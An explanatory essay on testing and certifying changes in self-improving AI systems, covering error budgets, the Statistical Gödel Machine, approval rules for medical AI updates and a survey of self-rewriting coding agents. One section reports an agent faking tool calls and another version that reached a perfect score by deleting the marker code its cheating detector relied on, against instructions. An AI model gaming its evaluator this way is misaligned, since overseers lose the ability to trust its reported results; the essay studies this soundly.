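If a developer retrains a model and tests the result, the certificate covers that set of weights, but not the training method, which might produce a worse model the next time. To certify the method, the developer would have to run it repeatedly and compare the results, so each of the hundreds of pairs in the table would require new training runs.

A certificate of improvement applies only to a fixed measure. A coding assistant that passes more tests may write code that is harder to maintain, and if nobody scores maintainability, the certificate won't show the decline. Changing the measure later requires new evidence, because proof of a gain on the old measure doesn't establish a gain on the new one.

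The test data must also resemble the tasks the system will face. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the world changes, and mention that advertisers often retrain their systems daily for this reason. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends continual revalidation because both the tasks and the evaluator can change over time, but revalidation will not help with a task that nobody has seen yet.

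Even perfect data can't certify an improvement if the candidate can influence the evaluator. Wu and colleagues assume that the candidate can't alter the scoring code, the test data or the record of past attempts, so a Statistical Gödel Machine, unlike Schmidhuber's original, can't freely rewrite the part of itself that checks rewrites. This restriction seems well worth accepting, but a candidate that recognises a test could still earn a certificate it didn't deserve.

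These certificates concern averages, which is their largest gap for a system facing ruin. Across many copies of System A, the leap raises the average chance of success from 0.70 to 0.799, so it would qualify for a certificate of average improvement even though it would ruin a fifth of the copies. The "worst 1%" in Laroche and colleagues' experiments does not fill this gap, because it refers to the training runs that produced the worst policies, and a policy with a good average can still sometimes fail disastrously.

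Suppose a candidate raises the success rate by 0.10 but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster on each task. There is a 55% chance that 600 tests will not reveal the problem. To be 95% sure that the risk is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a disaster. To be equally sure that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million.

The developer could instead include disasters in the score. If a disaster counts as −10, the differences range from −11 to 1, a span six times as wide as before. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming an average gain of 0.10 then takes 36 times as many pairs, or about 21,600. The tests would also have to run in a simulation or on isolated copies, where a disaster does no lasting harm.

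Another option is to forbid dangerous actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which limits a policy to actions judged safe from the data. In the experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. But someone has to specify the unsafe states in advance, and for a new kind of upgrade, they may fail to anticipate the state that ruins the system.

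## How to limit mistakes over a long series of accepted changes

Adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is a false acceptance. A 5% false acceptance rate may be low enough for a single test, but a system that keeps proposing changes to itself will run many tests. If ten candidates are no better than the incumbent and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. After 40 such candidates it is 87%, and after 100 it is 99.4%.

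A system that mostly proposes good changes will make fewer mistakes than this. But its developer usually doesn't know what share of the proposals are good, and that share probably falls as the easy improvements run out.

### Error budgets

An error budget is a limit on the probability of at least one false acceptance over the series. Each test gets part of the budget as its error rate, and that probability can't exceed the sum of these rates. A developer who plans 100 tests with a budget of 5% could give each an error rate of 0.05%.

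If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the parts must shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the budget. One schedule gives the kth test an error rate of

δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ (delta) is the whole budget. The parts add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so almost everything cancels in the sum. The table uses a budget of 5%. Its last column gives the number of paired tasks that Hoeffding's inequality requires to confirm an observed gain of 0.10.

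| Test | Error rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any test, with no budget | 5% | 600 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 740 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 960 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 1,540 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 2,440 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 3,360 |

Even the thousandth test needs less than six times as many pairs as a test with no budget, so shrinking gains are still a bigger problem than shrinking error rates.

A test uses up its part of the budget even if the candidate fails. If a developer restarted the numbering after every failure, each test would have an error rate of 2.5%, and a long series would be almost as unsafe as before.

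### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues built their Statistical Gödel Machine around an error budget. It handles each candidate in five steps:

1. Propose some changes and, if useful, screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate, then fix the exact versions to compare, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Deduct the test's part of the budget before seeing any results.
4. Compare the candidate with the incumbent on newly drawn tasks, and switch only if the candidate passes.
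5. Record the outcome, even if something interrupted the test, and propose the next change from whichever version is now in place.

In most of their experiments, the test works like a series of bets on the candidate. The system starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each task:

fortune after n tasks = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ)

Each X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one task. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the fortune has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever growing 40-fold. The first test has an error rate of 2.5%, so it accepts the candidate when the fortune reaches 40. The tenth test requires a fortune of 2,200. The system can check the fortune as often as it likes and stop early, whereas checking an ordinary test repeatedly would give a candidate that is no better extra chances to pass.

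The main theorem assumes that each test stays within its own error rate whatever happened in earlier tests. The chance of even one false acceptance is then at most δ, however long the series. The proof adds up the error rates, so the tests don't have to be independent, and the choice of candidate can depend on every earlier result. If the measure of performance also stays the same and nothing else alters the system, the probability that every accepted change is an improvement is at least 1 − δ.

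The theorem does not guarantee progress, since a system that rejected every change would satisfy it. Like a single certificate, it covers average performance but not rare, ruinous failures.

### When a budget costs more than it saves

Wu and colleagues tested the budget on the program that had often made bad changes when it relied on eight tasks. The program estimates the areas under 36 curves, and its score is the share it estimates accurately enough. The table compares four rules over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

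| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test with a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within a 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Rejecting everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under screening alone, every run with a false acceptance included at least one change that made the program worse. The budget prevented this, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons and raised the final score by less than two points. Ordinary 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. When the program had to estimate the areas more precisely, screening alone made no false acceptances, and the budget used three times as many comparisons to reach the same final score. The experiment is good evidence for confirming changes on more than eight tasks, but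 it gives no reason to prefer a budget to ordinary tests.

The budget did worse in a second set of simulations, which used imaginary candidates with known gains and losses. It cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but final utility was lower than with ordinary tests in all four versions of the simulation. It was about 4% lower when the best candidates had a gain of 0.25, and about 75% lower when they had a gain of only 0.10. Nearly all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes that made no difference. With ordinary tests, at most one run in 2,000 included a harmful change.

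Ordinary tests made few errors here partly because only about six worthless candidates per run passed screening. The tests also accepted fewer of these candidates than their 5% error rate allowed.

Some of the progress was lost because the bets were too large. For a candidate with a gain of 0.10, the test staked twice the Kelly fraction, so the fortune hardly grew. By the tenth test, such a candidate had only a 4.6% chance of passing. A better test would have helped, but no test with the same error rate and at most 512 comparisons could have accepted such a candidate more than 14.6% of the time.

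A budget is therefore most useful when a false acceptance would do lasting harm and the system can gather enough evidence to recognise real gains. If the likely mistake is swapping one version for an equally good one, ordinary tests are a better choice.

The evidence from actual machine learning is thin. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and tested two changes. The first, which continued training with smaller steps, passed easily and raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second scored 0.43 percentage points better on development data but failed its test. In 25,000 comparisons, only the candidate was right 401 times, and only the incumbent was right 405 times. The candidate was just 0.04 points better on the separate images, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy. But ordinary 5% tests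 would have led to the same two decisions, and two attempts cannot show how a long series would go.

In the 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues also stop counting several earlier results as certified improvements. In one, an image classifier gained an average of 2.35 points over 25 paired runs, but the lower confidence bound on the gain was about −80 points. They now describe an earlier ImageNet-100 series of 40 proposals as exploratory.

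### Why the changes eventually stop

Suppose each test uses ten comparisons with no ties. A candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. From the seventh test onwards, the schedule allows an error rate of less than 1 in 1,024, so even a perfect score is not enough and the system can never change again.

Wu and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for a good candidate as for a worthless one. Then a good candidate's chance of passing is at most C times the test's error rate. Since the error rates add up to at most δ, the expected number of acceptances over an endless series of tests is at most C × δ, so the system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes.

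With ten comparisons per test, C is at most 1,024, and the expected number of acceptances is at most 51. With 512 comparisons, the limit on expected acceptances has 153 digits, which is too large to help predict when a real system would stop. The limit also doesn't apply if later tests can use more and more evidence. The amount of evidence needn't grow quickly if the gains stay the same size, as the table of error rates shows. Starting a new budget would also let the changes continue, but it would give up the original guarantee for the system's lifetime.

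### How approved updates can make a system worse

A system can get worse even if every test gives the right answer, because the acceptance rule may allow small losses. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update medical AI without a separate review of each change.

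Diagnostic software has a sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. One plausible rule is to accept an update if it improves either figure and lowers the other by no more than five percentage points. Suppose each update lowers one figure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the figure that falls alternates from one update to the next. Each update satisfies the rule, but every two consecutive updates lower both figures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep".

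Feng and colleagues simulated a series like this, starting from a model with about 79% on both measures. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both figures fell to about 72% after roughly nine updates. When it compared each update with every version approved so far, they fell only to about 78%.

Comparing each update only with the original version worked equally well in that simulation but failed in another, where the proposed models improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. Once the approved model was much better than the original, this rule allowed large drops in performance. Both figures ended at 75%, compared with 80% under either of the other rules. Of the three rules, only comparison with every approved version did well in both simulations.

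It was also slower. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75%, versus 77% for comparing with the last version and 79% for approving everything.

Feng and colleagues avoid running out of budget by using a moving window. The budget used by a test becomes available again once the test is more than 15 time steps old. The guarantee is weaker because it limits the expected number of bad approvals within any one window but not over the system's lifetime. For control that lasts indefinitely, they suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

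### When the tasks change or the agent influences them

These budgets also depend on stable conditions. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, two versions took turns being the better one. Their rule approved models that happened to look better at the time, and average performance was 69%, compared with 71% for keeping the original. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore looks for approval rules that still control errors when the patient data shift.

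A self-improving agent can cause such shifts itself, because its behaviour affects the data it learns from and the tasks it meets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an agent design that keeps the language model fixed and changes only the instructions and software around it. Each change must pass a test that draws on a fixed error budget, and one of these tests extends the Statistical Gödel Machine. Sengupta treats it as an open question whether the guarantees still hold when the agent influences its own data.

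SEA's extra mechanisms raised the number of software problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model, and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the test based on the Statistical Gödel Machine out of these runs because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about that test. Each configuration ran only once. In the best case, SEA gained five problems and lost none, which would happen 3.1% of the time if each of the five were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. That result would pass a single test at the 5% level, but not the first test in a series that shares a 5% error budget.

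### Protecting what already works

A change that fixes an agent's failures may break something it used to do well. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* calls this forgetting and warns that it can happen whenever a system selects changes by their test scores. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance rule for this problem in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (first released as Safe Harness). They consider an agent that rewrites its own harness but keeps the same language model.

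Let Z be the share of tasks the incumbent fails and L the gain from doing better on those failures, measured as a share of all tasks. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where the incumbent succeeded. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Suppose System A fails 30% of its tasks. A change that fixes a third of those failures gains 10% of all tasks, so L is 0.10. If the change breaks at most 10% of the tasks the system already solved, D is at most 0.10, and the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.03. The rule sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D, and accepts a change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error. If the error rates of all the tests in a run add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is no smaller than the sum of the guaranteed gains.

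This rule can stop a good system from improving at all. System B fails only 2% of its tasks, so L can't exceed 0.02. If the rule allows D to be as high as 0.05, it must account for a possible loss of 0.049, so no change can pass. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest loss allowed, can remove this obstacle. But testing still takes more evaluations as the room for improvement shrinks. In the worst case they analyse, halving that room doubles the minimum number that any reliable method needs.

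In their experiment, an agent generated 288 modifications for solving data-science programming problems, and only two passed a validation test of 48 tasks. Further runs on separate tasks suggested that about a third of the modifications met the target, though with wide margins of error. One rejected modification raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. At least in that case, the agent had found a real improvement but didn't have enough evidence to accept it.

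### A limit on what the system can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, argue that testing performance is not enough if a system can keep making itself more flexible. Their example is a program that sorts points on a line into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any grouping of ten points, even a random one. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to existing data, so each increase can look like an improvement. Eventually the program can fit any grouping of the existing points, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it will sort new points correctly.

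A standard measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can sort in every possible way. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all models that an agent could become under its own rules. They prove that a standard learning guarantee holds if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough data, the agent will probably come close to the best model in the family, whatever process generates the data. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because the versions together may still have unlimited capacity.

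The proposed safeguard accepts a candidate only if it beats the incumbent on validation data by a set margin and belongs to a model family whose capacity was capped before those data were seen. The margin is wide enough to cover every model in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of tests. With an error budget, by contrast, each test uses up part of the allowed error. The margin also limits the number of accepted changes. If the agent starts with a 30% error rate, the best possible rate is 5%, and each change must cut the rate by at least one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 25 changes.

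The theorem does not show that a system without a cap will perform badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such guarantees imply. Finite memory also caps the capacity of any system on a real computer. But a model with a billion 16-bit weights could have a VC dimension of up to 16 billion, and a cap that high would guarantee little without a huge amount of data. Developers need a much lower cap that they can calculate and that still holds when an agent changes several parts of itself at once. Wang and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem.

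As with the Statistical Gödel Machine, the agent must not be able to rewrite its own acceptance rule, or it may loosen the cap for a quick gain. A second rule could protect the first, but then the second would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to solve this regress. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce it, or allowing only changes to the rule that provably keep the cap in place.

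## Which changes existing self-improving AI systems keep

Researchers have built many self-improving AI systems since 2023, and most keep changes based on much weaker evidence than a statistical certificate. The typical system is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness but not the underlying language model. It scores each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of problems, and uses the scores to decide which versions to develop further.

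Coding agents suit these experiments because rewriting a harness is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself. The usual benchmarks are SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source projects, and Polyglot, which uses exercises in several programming languages. SWE-bench has editions called Verified and Pro.

Two earlier systems led up to these agents. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), revised a solution-generating program based on how good its solutions were. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) used one agent to design others, test them and learn from the results, but the designer never changed. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (2025), the designer and the agent it designs are the same. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests its versions on benchmarks and has the best one write the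 next change to its own code.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added an archive of past versions, and most later systems build on it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) chooses which version to develop differently. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite its method of planning changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence about its failures. ELITE, from *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), does not score versions at all.

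| System | What it can change | How it scores a new version | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The program that generates solutions | Quality of the solutions | The program with the best solutions |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) | Other agents | Score on a benchmark | An archive of designs |
| SICA (2025) | Its own code | Score on coding benchmarks | The best version, which makes the next change |
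| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code | 10 tasks, then up to 60 or 200 | Every version that can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code | One task at a time | All versions, with most effort going to successful families |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Its own code, including how it plans changes | 10 tasks, then 60 for coding or 100 for reviewing papers | An archive of versions |
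| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Its own code | One task at a time, about 8 per version | As for the Huxley-Gödel Machine |
| ELITE (2026) | Its own code | No tasks, only checks that the program works | One version, which combines several changes |

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is closely related to self-improving AI systems. Zhang and colleagues group it with systems that use a language model to propose new solutions in code, so it mainly improves the solution rather than the agent.

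### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replace the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. On SWE-bench, their system repeats five steps:

1. Choose a version from the archive as the parent.
2. Show another language model a log of the parent failing a task, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new version on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and if it is then one of the top two and has solved over 40%, on another 140.
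5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance that the system chooses a version as a parent is proportional to

[1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + number of working children)]

A version's weight rises with its score and falls as it gains working children, so the search also tries versions it has explored less. A version that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick it.

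Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot tasks used in the search. Many of the improvements were ones a human programmer might have made. For example, the original editing tool could only overwrite whole files, but a later version could replace a chosen piece of text. Another change made the agent attempt a problem several times and pick the best answer.

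Some of these gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent for Polyglot had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and with either Claude model it scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but such a small gain is weak evidence.

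The system has two main ingredients, the archive and self-modification, and Zhang and colleagues tested it without each of them.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unchanged | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

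When the starting agent made every change, the scores rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that later versions of the full system were better at improving their own code.

In the run without an archive (the last row), the system replaced each version with the next one even if the next one was worse, so its failure shows only that a system should not keep every change that still runs. Comparing the full system with the row above tests whether an archive is better than keeping the best version, and the gap there is about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

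### Keep the best, keep an archive, or judge by descendants

A system that always builds on its best version avoids spending effort on weak ones, but it can get stuck. In the lineage that led to the final Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench, two versions scored below their parents before a later one reached a new high. A system that built only on its top scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage. An archive keeps lower-scoring versions available to build on, for much the same reason that an upgrade that is useless by itself can be worth accepting if it makes a valuable one possible.

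The direct evidence for the archive is thin. The 8-point gap on Polyglot is a difference of four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran their full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report only one figure for the version that always builds on the best agent. The full system also cost more to run. A run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without an archive or one in which the starting agent made every change.

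*Hyperagents* has better evidence on some of these questions, because it ran each method five times and tested the final agents on new tasks. One task was to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. Another was to write the reward function for training a simulated robot. The median scores were:

| Version of the system | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unchanged | 0 | 0.06 |
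| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| The starting agent's method of planning changes stays fixed | 0 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.12 |

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them. The variant without an archive again built on its latest version rather than its best, so these runs do not test the keep-the-best rule either.

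*Hyperagents* also shows that an agent can learn something general about how to improve. Agents that had evolved on reviewing and robotics were much better at producing agents to grade Olympiad mathematics, a task they had not seen. The improvements they carried over included keeping a memory between rounds and tracking how well past versions performed.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by its descendants as well as its own score. This makes sense if the goal is to end up with a good agent, since a mediocre version may still be a good starting point. According to Liu and colleagues, it adds up the successes S and failures F of a version and all its descendants. To choose what to develop next, it draws a random number for each version from

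Beta( κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F) )

and picks the version with the highest draw. The Beta distribution here centres on roughly the family's success rate and gets narrower as evidence accumulates, and κ (kappa) controls how much the draws vary.

Suppose version X solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while version Y solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 26 of 40. A rule based only on each version's own score would choose X. But when each version's results are combined with its descendants', the success rate is 32% for X and 60% for Y, so with κ = 1 the Huxley-Gödel Machine would nearly always develop Y.

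It also limits how fast the archive grows. It creates a new version only when the total number of task attempts, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, is at least as large as the number of versions in the archive. Otherwise it uses the next attempt to test an existing version. With α = 0.6, 200 attempts allow about 24 versions.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that a system with the true value of this family measure could, under certain assumptions, reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the measure from whichever descendants a version has produced. A new version has no descendants, so the system has to judge that version's promise by its own few results.

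Ren and colleagues compared the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines using the same starting agent and language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over three runs each, the Darwin version averaged 86.7% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks and the Huxley version 88.3%, a difference of one task. In this comparison, the Huxley version's method of judging versions by their descendants hardly changed the result, but it cut the time from 43 hours to 16 and the cost from $45 to $30.

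Earlier systems based each change on a single failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare a version's attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an archived version from another family. If the other version solved the task, the failing version looks for what the successful one did differently.

With 200 task attempts each, the Huxley version raised a small open model's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel version raised it to 93.2%. Without the comparison between families, the Mendel version reached only 74.6%. So weaker versions may be worth keeping as evidence even if nobody builds on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for few repeat runs, and on SWE-bench Verified the Mendel version led by only three tasks out of 60.

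### Why the best score is usually too high

All the systems that use scores share a statistical problem. A version's score depends partly on luck, so the version with the highest score has probably had more luck than most.

Suppose a system makes 20 versions that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any task, and the system scores each on 60 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is

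√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner appears to solve 62% of tasks when it really solves 50%. If the system had started from a version that also had a true success rate of 50%, it would report a 12-point improvement even though the new version was no better.

| Tasks per version | Inflation of the best of 20 | Inflation of the best of 80 |
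|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 points | 36 points |
| 60 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Testing the winner on new tasks removes the bias, because its expected score on them is 50% again. Adding new tasks to the old ones removes only part of the bias. If the winner above attempts 140 new tasks and the system pools them with the original 60, its expected score is 53.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine pools tasks this way for its top versions on SWE-bench.

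Picking the top scorer still works when the versions really differ, but the score overstates the gain. If the versions' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the top scorer of 20 would score about 17 points above average but would really be only about 8.5 points better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results fit this pattern. The best agent scored 38.0% (19 of 50) on the tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so if the agent solved the same 19 both times, it solved only 29% of the other 175. The starting agent scored about 14% on both sets, so most of the improvement was real, but the 38% score overstates it.

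Such a gap can arise by luck, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. That kind of luck disappears if the winning harness attempts the same tasks again. The harness may also happen to suit those particular tasks, in which case its score will stay high until someone tries it on different ones. Wang and colleagues see the same danger in a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass.

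Gains on the tasks that guide a system's search may carry over very little to other benchmarks. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Darwin and Huxley versions gained 27 and 28 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided their search, but neither version's score on SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot changed by more than 1.3 points.

ELITE had no access to its versions' results on any benchmark. In each round it makes seven separate changes to the same parent, reads the code, and combines the changes that seem compatible into one new version. It gained 26 points on Pro, almost as much as the other two systems, and gained 9 on Verified and 5 on Polyglot. Its gain on Pro cannot come from selection bias, since it did not select for high scores on Pro. The other two systems' gains on Pro were probably mostly real too, but specific to that kind of task.

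Ren and colleagues also tried replacing ELITE's merging step with a choice among the seven changed versions.

| How the system makes its next version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unchanged | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Merge compatible changes | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Pick the top scorer on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Pick the one a language model prefers in paired comparisons | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |

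Picking the top scorer gave the best result on Pro but made the agent slightly worse than the starting agent on Polyglot. Repeatedly selecting on a small set of tasks would be expected to produce this pattern, although each of the two selection methods ran only once. The paired comparisons imitate SIFT, the method from *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026). They don't require running tasks, but the drop to 46% on Polyglot suggests that a model's assessment of a change can also be badly wrong.

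### When an agent games the measure

A version can also earn a high score by interfering with the measurement. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output without calling the tool. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

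To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was faking a call. Each version tried three tasks and got a score from 0 to 2. It scored 2 if it really used tools throughout and no fake calls were detected.

One version reached 1.67 by honest means, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting fake tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still fake tool calls, but the detector had nothing to find.

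A rule that kept only the top scorer would have kept the version that cheated and discarded the one that did not. The archive preserved both, along with a record of every change, but the researchers had to inspect the code to tell them apart. They had also hidden the detection code from the agent, and cheating was more common when they did not.

A long search makes this problem worse, because the system needs to find a successful cheat only once. If 1% of new versions get a perfect score by cheating, the chance that at least one does so is 55% among 80 versions and 78% among 150. More test tasks would reduce the effect of luck but would not help here, since a version that has disabled the detector passes every time.

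Cheating was also possible in the main experiments because the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task. It could have proposed code that contained the answers, but Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

Most of these systems don't let the agent change its evaluator. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, the agent could rewrite how it planned changes but not how the system scored versions or chose parents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) partly relaxes this restriction. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, it uses a reviewer agent that gives an early judgement on each task and evolves together with the coding agent. The system still runs the full benchmark afterwards, which matters because a reviewer that evolves with the coding agent could come to approve of that agent's mistakes.

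### Failures that cost nothing

Many of the changes these systems try are disastrous. Only 51% of the versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. The rest could neither solve tasks nor repair themselves, which would be ruin for a system with no backup. At that rate, a single agent that adopted every change permanently would have a 26% chance of surviving two changes and a 4% chance of surviving five.

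The Darwin Gödel Machine survived its failed changes because it made each change to a copy and discarded the broken ones. Each failure used up only one of its 80 rounds. Even the version without an archive kept its last working agent. It makes sense to try almost anything that might work under those conditions, but the results are no evidence that an agent should take the same risks with its only copy.

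ELITE comes closer to adopting changes on trust, since it keeps a single version and does not check whether performance has improved. Ren and colleagues examined seven changed versions from one round. Six solved 77–83% of the Pro tasks, and the other solved 3%. Over a full run of ten rounds, ELITE adopted five new versions, and performance fell twice. It still rose from 60% to 87% overall, but only because its mistakes were small enough for later changes to make up for them.

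Much of its success depended on basic checks that confirm the new program runs, has the parts it needs and can complete a simple tool call. Without them, the final agent averaged 52% across the three benchmarks, compared with 63% for the agent it started from. These checks are easy to run and catch obvious failures, so System A or B should certainly use them. They would not catch a candidate that runs well but pursues a different goal.

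The experiments also cover only a narrow kind of upgrade. The language model stays fixed, so the agent can neither damage nor improve its most important part. Sengupta, whose agent accepts changes only if they pass a statistical test, found that the choice of language model affected results more than anything his system added. Retraining the model would be a larger change, and copies of the model would take more resources to make and test.

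All these agents worked on problems with automatic tests, and the researchers ran most of the agents in sandboxes. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no network access. They warn that if agents had access to production systems or outside storage, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to trace or undo.

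## How large and how frequent changes should be: evidence from evolution

Self-improving coding agents try changes and keep some of them, much as natural selection keeps some mutations. Biologists have studied how the size and frequency of mutations affect a population's progress, and some of their results apply to any system that improves by trial and error.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher compared adaptation to focusing a microscope by turning its knobs at random. A tiny turn has almost an even chance of sharpening the image, while a large one will probably blur it.

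In his model, an organism has n traits, and one combination of them is the best possible. The organism is at a distance z from that optimum and becomes fitter as it gets closer. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction. If θ (theta) is the angle between this step and the direct route to the optimum, then

new distance² = z² + r² − 2rz × cos θ

The mutation therefore helps if cos θ is more than r/(2z). When there are many traits, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the direct route. The cosine then roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. So the chance that a mutation helps depends only on its scaled size:

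x = r√n / (2z)

A mutation's scaled size is how many standard deviations above average the cosine has to be for the mutation to help. Very small mutations help almost half the time, those with a scaled size of 1 help 16% of the time, and those with a scaled size of 2 help 2% of the time.

Suppose an organism has 100 traits and is 10 units from the optimum. A mutation that moves it 2 units has a scaled size of 1. If the organism were 5 units away, or had 400 traits, the same mutation would have a scaled size of 2. Large random changes are therefore less likely to help complex systems and systems that already work well.

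As a rough illustration, suppose a system's distance from the optimum is proportional to its failure rate. If System A fails 30% of the time and System B fails 2% of the time, A is 15 times as far from the optimum as B. A random change with a scaled size of 0.2 for A would have a 42% chance of helping it. The same change would have a scaled size of 3 for B and about a 1 in 740 chance of helping it.

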